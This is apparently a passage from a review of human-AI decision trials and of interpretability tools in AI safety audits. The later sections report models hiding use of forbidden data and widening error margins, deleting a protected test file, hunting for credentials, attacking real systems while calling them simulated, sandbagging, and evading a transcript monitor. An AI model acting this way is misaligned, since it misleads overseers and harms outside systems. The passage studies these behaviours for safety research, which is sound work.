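The trial needs a set of cases with known answers and four results on them: people alone, the AI alone, people who see the AI's recommendation, and people who see the recommendation with an explanation. Researchers assign participants to the groups at random, then count the results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. Let p be the share of cases on which the AI is right, a the share of those on which people accept its answer, and r the share of the AI's errors on which people reach the right answer anyway. Then

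accuracy = p · a + (1 − p) · r

Overreliance is accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Overall accuracy cannot distinguish between them. Suppose an AI is right on 80 percent of cases. One group accepts 80 percent of its correct answers and corrects half of its errors, so the group's accuracy is 0.64 + 0.10, or 74 percent. Another group accepts 90 percent of the correct answers and corrects a tenth of the errors, so its accuracy is 0.72 + 0.02, also 74 percent, but it leaves nearly twice as many of the AI's errors uncorrected.

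Some errors that look like overreliance on AI would have happened without it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. On the items that GPT-4 had labelled wrongly, tutors who saw the label gave the wrong answer 66 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for tutors who saw no label. The label therefore accounts for about 14 points of the error rate, and the rest reflects items that people find hard even without AI.

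Testing the AI alone can reverse a study's conclusion about a tool. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), the balanced accuracy of 11 radiologists rose from 0.698 when they worked alone to 0.743 with a model's help, but the model alone scored 0.824. By this measure, the radiologists would have done better to accept the model's answer every time. When the radiologists' input supported the model instead, the score was 0.841.

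Scrambled explanations are another useful control when studying the effect of explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the features in its explanations, so that each feature appeared with another feature's contribution, and showed the result to clinicians in ten cases without telling them. If people respond to scrambled explanations as they do to real ones, they are reacting to the presence of an explanation and not to its content.

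Trials like these need many cases where the AI is wrong. By a standard approximation, researchers need roughly 400 decisions on such cases in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in r from 40 to 50 percent. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, that means about 4,000 decisions per group. Most researchers therefore select cases so that the AI is wrong on at least a quarter of them, but participants who see errors this often may become more watchful than they would be in ordinary work.

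### Earlier trials, 2021 to 2024

The best-known medical trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the participants also saw explanations of the predictions, given as saliency maps (heatmaps) of the X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time.

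| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Ordinary model with heatmap | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

One biased model predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article for the researchers' university, that its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which have no bearing on pneumonia. The flaw was visible to anyone who knew how to read the heatmaps, yet showing them to clinicians restored only 2.3 points of accuracy, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial can't rule out a modest benefit, but even the top of that interval is well short of the 11.3 points by which the biased model lowered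 accuracy. Like the participants in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, the clinicians had no warning of a flaw.

Explanations also added little in a smaller experiment with specialists. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5 percent accurate alone, 87.7 percent with an AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

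Barez and colleagues would test people's understanding of a model, the last of their five dimensions, by having them predict its behaviour. They warn that these studies are expensive and that an explanation clear to interpretability researchers may mean nothing to a domain expert, or the reverse. Earlier experiments show that passing such a test does not guarantee better decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) had 3,800 lay people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. All participants saw the same predicted prices, but the model used two features for some and eight for others, and some saw its formula while others saw a black box. Most apartments were ordinary, but the last two were odd, such as one with three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model made large errors on them.

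People who saw the formula with two features were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely when that would have helped them. People who saw a formula were worse than people who saw a black box at correcting the model's large errors. The pattern held when the researchers lowered New York prices to typical American ones.

In a third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model. The researchers then measured

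weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's prediction − first estimate)

so that someone who moves from $800,000 to $900,000 after a prediction of $1,000,000 has a weight of 0.5. This time, seeing the formula did not make people worse at catching errors. In a fourth experiment, the harm reappeared, but it vanished for participants who saw a message pointing out that an apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula took up attention that people would otherwise have given to the apartment. A nurse who studies a display of the model's features could miss something in the message for the same reason.

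Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each result in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23).

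People and AI together did better than either alone when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the review used the same design for different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 and the combination 69. In identifying birds in pictures, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 and the combination 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

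On average, whether the AI supplied an explanation or a confidence level made no significant difference. Results varied widely between experiments, so an explanation could still help with a particular task. But the average undermines the assumption that adding one will help, and gives a clinic reason to measure how well its nurses and its model each perform alone before combining them.

### Three trials from 2026 that disagree

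In more recent trials, a language model writes the explanations in ordinary prose. Three of these trials reached different conclusions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) asked people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) had people judge whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable. In the table, arrows run from the result with the AI's answer alone to the result with an explanation added.

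| | Cohen and colleagues, LSAT | Marusich and colleagues | Mishra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80, in four groups | 320, in eight groups | 240, in four groups |
| AI right | 60% | roughly 67 to 76% | 75% |
| Accepted correct advice | 62.5% → 89.2% | rose | 69.9% → 74.6% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 27.5% → 47.5% | fell | 40.0% → 37.7%, not significant |
| Overall accuracy | 48.5% → 72.5% | no significant change | about 62% → 65% |

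In the LSAT experiment, explanations helped people accept the AI's correct answers and reject its wrong ones. The group that read them was the only one to exceed the AI's own 60 percent accuracy. In the second trial, people followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation, but the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. Marusich and colleagues also asked the language model for persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations. Neither raised accuracy, and the extremely persuasive ones slowed people down. In the used-car trial, explanations made people more willing to accept correct advice but no better at rejecting wrong advice. No group in that trial reached the 75 percent accuracy it would have achieved by accepting all the AI's recommendations.

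The tasks differ in how much a reader can check. An LSAT question contains everything needed to settle the answer, so a careful reader can find the faulty step in a bad argument. A student's record doesn't determine whether she will pass, so an explanation can only list plausible reasons. A car buyer can check a remark about scratches against the photographs, but can't check the conclusion about the price that way. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that reliance depends more on whether people can verify a claim than on whether they receive an explanation.

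This account doesn't explain every result. Explanations written by experts raised LSAT accuracy to only 55.5 percent. Cohen and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 people solved RAVEN puzzles, which involve finding the missing panel of a visual pattern. Answers to these puzzles can also be fully checked, yet no form of explanation improved on giving people the AI's answer alone. People who read explanations from a language model recovered from 16.2 percent of its errors, the lowest figure among the four kinds of AI support, although the differences were not significant. Perhaps a description of a visual pattern is harder to check than a written argument. The LSAT finding also comes from groups of 20 people answering ten questions each, so it needs to be replicated before anyone uses it to design a clinical display.

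### When a gain in acceptance is worth having

The used-car result is probably the most useful of the three for planning, because it resembles what many explanations seem to do: people accept more advice of every kind. Whether that is good depends on how often the AI is right. The task had two possible answers, so overriding wrong advice always gave the right one. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice by 4.7 points and lowered rejection of wrong advice by 2.3, so

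change in accuracy = p × 4.7 − (1 − p) × 2.3

At the trial's p of 0.75 this is 3.5 − 0.6, a gain of about 3 points, which matches the measured improvement. The change is zero when p = 2.3 / (4.7 + 2.3), or about 0.33, so on these point estimates explanations improve accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 33 percent of the time. Random guessing on a question with two answers is right half the time, so any AI worth using is above this threshold.

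The break-even point depends on how much the share of wrong advice that people reject falls, which is uncertain. The estimated fall of 2.3 points could be due to chance. At the unfavourable end of the 95 percent interval, the share falls by about 8.5 points, from 40 percent to about 31.5, and the break-even point is 8.5 / (4.7 + 8.5), or 64 percent.

The result also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The calculation counts a wrongly accepted recommendation and a wrongly rejected one as equally bad. Suppose accepting wrong advice does ten times as much harm, as it might if the AI classifies a stroke as routine. At p = 0.75 the benefit is still 3.5, but the loss is 0.25 × 2.3 × 10, or 5.8, so the explanations do net harm. They break even only if the AI is right 83 percent of the time. A clinic can redo this calculation with its own estimates of harm if its trial reports results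 separately for right and wrong advice. It is hard to avoid assuming that people would behave the same way with a better or worse AI than the one in the trial.

Mishra and colleagues tested another display that did worse. They had the AI assess each car three times, from the photographs, from the specifications and from both, and showed some participants the separate assessments. Acceptance of correct advice rose from 69.8 to 74.7 percent, but rejection of wrong advice fell from 41.9 to 35.8 percent, this time significantly. By the same arithmetic, the display improves decisions overall only if the AI is right more than about 55 percent of the time. The researchers had chosen cases so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the photograph and specification assessments agreed, but people still treated agreement as confirmation. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change their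 decisions.

### Experts, and experts after two years

All three 2026 trials used lay participants, and experts may behave differently. Without AI, trained tutors in the tutoring experiment did no better than lay people. With AI, they did somewhat worse because they more often overrode correct advice. Across all conditions, tutors averaged 71 percent and lay people 75 percent, with an AI that was right on 80 percent of the items. In the two groups combined, written reasoning increased overreliance, while highlighted phrases did not, and neither improved accuracy. Both kinds of explanation slowed people down. Tutors took about 6 seconds per item with the label alone and 10 to 12 seconds with explanations. Expertise in a field thus doesn't guarantee skill at judging an AI's advice, though this task was narrow and the tutors were young, with an average age of 22.

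Experts' habits also change over months, which a half-hour experiment cannot measure. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Tan, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI tool for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the AI's positive findings at first and 12 percent by the second year. Some still rejected half of the positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them.

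The fall from 30 to 12 percent may mean that radiologists learned the tool's strengths, or that they stopped looking as hard. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but mortality is too coarse a measure to detect a small rise in missed errors. A hospital could distinguish the two possibilities by occasionally inserting past cases on which the AI is known to have erred and tracking how often its staff catch the errors. The study was also observational and looked at AI findings in general, without comparing explanations.

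### Which presentations help, and why

The clearest case is for giving people evidence they can inspect. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people claims to assess, along with an AI's verdict, its certainty and, in some groups, an explanation. Participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research, and they could open the two documents the AI had based its answer on. They named these documents as the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong, certain or uncertain. They consulted the documents less when they had an explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed weak. The more people trusted the system, the more they relied on its explanations rather than the documents.

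These findings describe what people used and do not prove that their decisions improved. A related experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer. Kim and colleagues studied how people use a language model's answers to factual questions. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on incorrect ones. Warren and colleagues note that people given such links clicked on them only 22 to 28 percent of the time, so the mere presence of a reputable source may partly explain the reduced reliance. For this reason, they put the documents in the same window in their own study.

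Similarly, the nurse can read the patient's words about her numb left hand and assess them using her clinical knowledge. Highlighting those words can help the nurse even if the highlight poorly reflects how the model reached its output, because it directs her to evidence about the patient. It can also mislead her if the phrase that matters isn't highlighted.

Deciding before seeing the advice is a form of cognitive forcing. It makes people look at the case without distraction and gives them their own answer to compare with the AI's. The third apartment experiment fits this explanation, since seeing the formula did no harm to people who had estimated first. But people can also stick to a wrong first answer. Cohen and colleagues had 27 people answer RAVEN puzzles, then see the AI's answer, then see an explanation. For each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale, the odds of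 switching to a conflicting AI answer fell by about 42 percent. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to only 49.8 percent after participants saw the AI's answer, although the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time. The explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8 percent. Answering first therefore suits experts who are good at the task unaided. It also takes effort, so a busy clinic might reserve it for difficult messages.

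A third proposal, evaluative AI, replaces the single recommendation with evidence for and against each option. An ordinary explanation gives only the case for the AI's answer, so the reader has to think of the objections. For the dizzy patient, the display would show the nurse what suggests a side effect of the new pill and what suggests a stroke. This approach has less experimental support than inspectable evidence, though the reasoning is attractive. Mishra and colleagues mention one experiment in which people who discussed with a system their disagreements over individual aspects of a decision relied on it more appropriately than people given ordinary explanations. The group's own used-car trial shows that displaying conflicting assessments is not enough. They recommend showing separate assessments only when they conflict, explaining the conflict, and stating what it means for the system's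 reliability.

Confidence scores alone have had mixed results. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* describes an experiment in which they brought people's trust closer to the AI's accuracy but did not improve their decisions. People could not tell right answers from wrong ones that had the same score. In the LSAT trial, people who saw the AI's probabilities scored 47.0 percent, compared with 48.5 percent for those who saw only its answer. On the RAVEN puzzles, probabilities gave the highest accuracy of any display, 60.5 percent, but not by a significant margin.

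Cohen and colleagues then recalculated those RAVEN results under a fixed rule that accepts the AI's answer when its first choice is clearly more probable than its second, and otherwise keeps the person's answer. The rule scored 69.5 percent. This is only a benchmark, because they applied the rule to responses they already had. But it suggests that a score may be more useful for deciding whether the AI or the person handles a case than as a figure for the person to interpret.

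### Trials with readings of activations

Almost all of this evidence concerns heatmaps, formulas, probabilities and written explanations. Few researchers have shown people readings of a language model's activations, and their studies do not establish whether a probe score improves an expert's decisions about cases. AI auditors use model internals to investigate the model itself, which is a different job from deciding cases.

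The closest thing to a controlled trial involved lay people. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, asked participants to design chatbots for emotional support by writing instructions for a small language model. Some saw a diagram of scores for traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, which the software computed from the model's activations using differences of averages. Others had an ordinary interface. Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse, so they could have learned from the scores. But people who saw the diagram did not revise their instructions differently, although they trusted the chatbot significantly more. Greater trust without better choices may make overreliance more likely.

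Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, had earlier shown chatbot users what the model had inferred about their age, gender, education and social status. Users liked seeing these inferences, which helped them expose biased behaviour. This is useful for people who suspect unfair treatment, but the study did not measure decisions that had a known right answer.

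Two other studies involved experts. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of sparse autoencoder features and predicted which passages would activate them. Their averaged ratings had an AUROC of 0.92 and were right for 27 of 30 passages. The researchers drew the features from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so typical features may be harder to understand. The experiment shows that medical experts can understand good descriptions, but it did not test whether the descriptions would help them treat patients.

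Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, interviewed eight machine-learning practitioners while they debugged an image model. The participants first saw which sparse autoencoder features had contributed to a wrong answer, and then received controls for suppressing or amplifying those features. Seven worked out that text pasted onto a picture had misled the model, and all eight recognised a gender bias in how it classified jobs. Six based their trust mainly on how the model responded to their changes, which is better evidence than a plausible label. All eight corrected both errors, including participants who had not found the cause. Participants noted that such a correction may work for one picture and fail on the next. Because the controls always came second, practice may explain part of the improvement.

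Most of the explanations in these trials gave reasons for the AI's answer, but a probe score is closer to a second assessment from the same model, like the separate assessments in the used-car trial. In the clinic, the score is again valuable when it is high and the draft is reassuring. The used-car trial gives little reason to expect that a nurse will act on such a conflict just because her screen shows both. The display could instead flag only conflicts and show how often the draft was wrong in past conflicts of that kind. A trial with all four groups would be needed to test whether this improves her decisions.

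## Using model internals in safety investigations and release decisions

AI developers and outside auditors examine a model's internals to decide whether a new model is safe to release, or to find out why an existing one misbehaved. They often have days or weeks to follow up a lead, so an output with many wrong details can still help them. But they rarely have known answers to check an output against, because nobody can look up what a model was trying to do. A clinic, by contrast, can ask physicians which messages were emergencies.

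### How a natural language autoencoder works

Natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in ordinary sentences, have become one of Anthropic's main tools for this work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build each one from three copies of the model they want to study.

The first copy stays unchanged, and the researchers record its activations at one token, from a middle or later layer, as a list of numbers h. The second copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with h inserted where a token would normally go. Without access to the text that produced h, it writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The third copy, the reconstructor, takes only this description as input and outputs its own list of numbers, ĥ.

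Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with h as the right answer. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, as training makes descriptions that led to a small difference more likely. The researchers track progress with

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

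where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

A verbalizer that starts as a copy of the model produces nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first train both copies of the model on summaries written by another model, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. In early experiments without this step, some descriptions became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

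That meant the two copies might develop a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The reconstructor also lets researchers test a description by editing it, reconstructing activations from both versions, and steering the model with the difference. In one toy experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered accordingly, the model gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random direction. But the behaviour was fragile and did not appear in the public version of the model.

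### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used these descriptions in its safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it in February 2026. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

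Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, and so traced a puzzling behaviour to a fault in the data that developers could correct. This is the most convincing of their cases because the confirmation came from outside the model.

A second case concerned possible dishonesty. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive.

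They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to an output. The graph confirmed that the model had computed the answer early and given it more weight than the tool's result. This is evidence for where 491 came from, but much weaker evidence about the model's intent.

The third finding was evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will be too favourable. Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions showed signs of this awareness in 16 percent of runs of a test for destructive coding, although the model never mentioned it in writing. The figure was 26 percent on a popular programming benchmark and under 1 percent in real conversations.

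Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the readings changed as expected. They compared readings from tests with readings from real use, steered the model towards and away from evaluation awareness, and rewrote prompts to be more realistic. The readings moved in the predicted direction each time, though some differences after rewriting were within the margin of error. The steering result is the least surprising, because steering adds the concept to the same activations that the verbalizer reads.

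Researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if the description of any one token showed awareness of being tested. The percentages are therefore shares of responses, not estimates of how strongly the model suspected a test. On a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, this method found less awareness than the model expressed openly, because the sample usually missed the relevant passage.

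The system card for Opus 4.6, the test report Anthropic published with the model, covers an experiment in which researchers used steering to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. The model became somewhat more willing to cooperate with misuse, but rates of blackmail and research sabotage stayed near zero. Anthropic therefore warned that the model might assist misuse more often in real use than in its tests. It also offered an innocent explanation, that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse.

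In the same system card, Anthropic also judged whether the model could do the work of one of its entry-level researchers, which affected the safeguards its policy required. Automated tests had become too easy to settle the question, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Internal evidence played no comparable part. Five employees at first thought the model could already replace such a researcher or would likely be able to within three months. When Anthropic asked them to clarify, all five either had a different threshold in mind or took a more pessimistic view.

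### False statements and other limits

Descriptions usually get the theme right but often include false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that further training did not make these errors rarer. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true than those that appeared once. Deleting a true statement tended to harm reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular statement was true.

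All these checks concern statements about the text, which anyone can compare with the original, but no such comparison is possible for statements about what the model intends. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it may infer a plausible intention that the activations do not contain. It may also miss information that the model cannot put into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor.

The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so using it on every token of a transcript longer than roughly 10,000 tokens is impractical. For longer transcripts, investigators have to choose which parts to examine, and they can miss a problem if they choose badly.

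### Auditing exercises with a planted objective

Researchers can also plant a hidden motive in a model and see whether auditors find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built such a model for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents that described 52 biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models scored recipes higher if they contained chocolate and answers lower if they advised people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

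Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The exercise shows that access matters, but not how much reading activations helped, because the successful teams also had the training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with the AI agent Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting flaws in reward models. Anthropic reports that the agent succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with a natural language autoencoder but no training data, and in less than 3 percent without the autoencoder, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoder features revealed the model's individual habits, such as adding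 chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

Despite the improvement, these auditors still failed at least 85 percent of the time on a model whose makers had planted a problem. The result also depended on which layer the autoencoders were trained on. Those trained on a later layer picked up particular biases but not the reward-model concept, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to use.

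Reading activations was also not always the best method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that text search worked well alone, and the autoencoder added nothing, when the agent could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents. The agent did worse with the full training data because it mostly searched the later stages, treating them as the likely source of the misbehaviour. An auditor with access to training data should therefore search all of it, whatever other tools are available.

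UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published another auditing exercise in December 2025. It tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging on a set of models that included ordinary ones, so that it could also count false accusations. The investigators could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the ordinary ones. Training a model briefly on correct answers recovered hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved ordinary models as well, so an improvement was not proof of sandbagging.

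### Internal evidence in the Mythos system cards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model than Opus 4.6, used readings of the model's internals to interpret specific incidents. In one, the model was told not to read database records containing the answer to its task. It wrote an overly broad search, saw the answer, and submitted it without saying it had seen it. It also widened the stated margin of error so that the result would look less suspicious.

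Sparse autoencoder features related to cheating were active after the answer appeared, but no worrying feature was active when the model wrote the search. Anthropic took this as a sign that the initial exposure to the answer was an accident. The model's written discussion of how to avoid looking suspicious already revealed the cover-up, so the internal evidence mainly changed the view of how the incident began.

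An inactive feature is weak evidence of innocence, as another case in the same system card illustrates. The model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. Descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader at about 10 percent of tokens, but no sparse autoencoder feature for graders was active. Anthropic trusted the descriptions and suggested that its sparse autoencoders might have been too small to learn such a feature. The same limitation could explain why no relevant feature was active during the database search.

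A feature's label can also mislead about its effect. In another incident, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials while a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Strengthening that feature made the model more likely to refuse and less likely to continue the search. A developer who assumed that the feature caused the search and suppressed it could therefore have made the search more likely. In this case suppression also reduced the searches, because the model used ordinary methods instead, but the developer could not have known this without running the experiment.

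Anthropic also compared two measures of evaluation awareness and found that a probe's results agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's. When it used steering to suppress this awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview, the model misbehaved moderately more, though still less than Opus 4.6 did without steering. Steering is a useful way to bring internal evidence into a release decision because it helps estimate how much the test results might overstate the model's good behaviour. The estimate assumes that steering removes the awareness without disturbing anything else.

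The researchers had less success explaining how training had produced the model's aggressive behaviour. They could not trace the behaviour to particular internal patterns, but in some cases a simple search for key phrases found training examples that had reinforced it.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reported that the model sometimes acted recklessly in pursuit of a user's goals, and that evidence from its internals indicated it was aware of breaking rules as it did so. Anthropic still released the model. A few weeks later, the company found that the model had behaved worse than the audit had suggested.

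### The September 2026 incident assessment

Four Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In July, Anthropic described the incidents known at that point as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that their surroundings were simulated. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that two of the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and that the behaviour was reckless.

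Anthropic combined several methods to reach this view. The table gives the main results for Mythos 5.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Show each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of the model | The copies judged 79% to be signs of a real system; the original model's reasoning did so for about 1% of its actions |
| Edit the transcript to make the target look real, then rerun the model from the decision to attack | The model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often as before |
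| State outright that the target is on the public internet | The model stopped trying to publish the package by its original route |
| Read activations with a natural language autoencoder | For 44 of the 234 actions where the model wrote that things were simulated, descriptions suggested that they were real |
| Measure how closely activations resemble those that precede words such as "perhaps" | 11.6% of positions in sentences calling the environment simulated, against 8.2% in a matched comparison |

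The reruns provide the strongest support because they measure what the model does when the evidence changes. Anthropic called the activation readings inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive that the model's statements differed from its internal state. The 44 cases are hard to interpret without knowing how often such descriptions appear when the model has no reason for doubt. A description such as "building a justification for continuing" could also be an accurate summary of the text, since the model was writing a justification.

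Anthropic did make a comparison for another model involved, an unreleased research model. In 210 answers, the model said it would not attack a real target but carried on anyway, and 10 of these answers showed a stable sign of rationalisation. None of the answers in which it stopped showed this sign. If that comparison group was the 15 other answers to the same question, the absence of the sign would be unsurprising, because at a rate of 10 in 210 there is a 48 percent chance that 15 answers would contain none.

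The assessment led Anthropic to describe the incidents as misaligned behaviour instead of operational failure, and to add tests in which the only solution lies outside the permitted area. The behavioural evidence alone would probably have led to both changes. The incidents also led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, a change its August risk report discussed before the assessment appeared in September.

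### Why unreliable written reasoning increases the demand

Anthropic said the methods it trusted most were reading the model's written reasoning and asking it follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting that kind of evidence. This preference is reasonable only as long as the written reasoning remains informative, and Anthropic acknowledges that models do not always write down everything they are thinking. For example, when Mythos Preview deleted the test file, it wrote nothing about grading, but descriptions of its activations referred to it.

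A model's written reasoning can mislead even when it is readable. Anthropic tested whether an AI monitor that reviews transcripts would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's repeated claim to be in a simulation and concluded that no harm was being done. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

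Activations provide evidence that does not depend on what a model writes. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report that draws on 25 expert interviews, treats auditing before release, monitoring in use and investigation after incidents as parts of the same problem, since all three rely on people seeing what a system is doing. However, Anthropic was less certain of its interpretability results than of the written reasoning, because the former are sensitive to implementation details and leave more room for interpretation.

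### What the laboratories expect from interpretability

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for testing models' internals before release. He compared these tests to medical scans, said they could find tendencies to deceive or seek power, and set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027. He also wanted developers to keep the tests separate from training so that they remain an independent check. A model trained to pass the tests might learn to do so without becoming safer.

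Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that existing tools capture only part of a model's computation and that researchers cannot show that the rest contains no deception. He also considered behavioural tests unreliable, so he wanted to use interpretability as one layer of protection among several.

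Later that year his team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which it gave up the ambition of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. The team now chooses concrete safety problems, measures progress on them, and tries simple methods first. An earlier investigation by two of its members illustrates the approach. A Gemini model had appeared to resist being shut down. By reading the model's reasoning and changing the prompt, they found that unclear instructions explained the behaviour, without needing to examine its activations.

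The evidence from 2026 is closer to Nanda's view. Natural language autoencoders have produced leads that investigators would have struggled to find otherwise, but a success rate of 12 to 15 percent is far from reliable detection. Amodei's argument was about what the tools could become, so these results do not refute it. Anthropic treats evidence from model internals as one of several kinds of evidence. One of its risk reports lists exploratory interpretability work after five other kinds of evidence that a model could not have undermined its own safety assessment.

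### What a finding needs before it moves a release decision

How much corroboration a finding needs depends on the decision it would be used to support. Delaying a release for a few days of extra tests does little harm if the finding is wrong, so a theme that recurs at neighbouring tokens and appears less often in ordinary conversations is enough to justify the delay.

Withholding or restricting a model for longer requires more evidence. Investigators should compare the finding with similar transcripts in which the suspected problem is absent, using enough of them to distinguish a real difference from chance. They should also check it with a second method that could fail for different reasons. Agreement between a verbalizer and a sparse autoencoder helps, but both use the same activations, and both may respond to a topic such as malware whether the model is carrying out an attack or defending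 against one.

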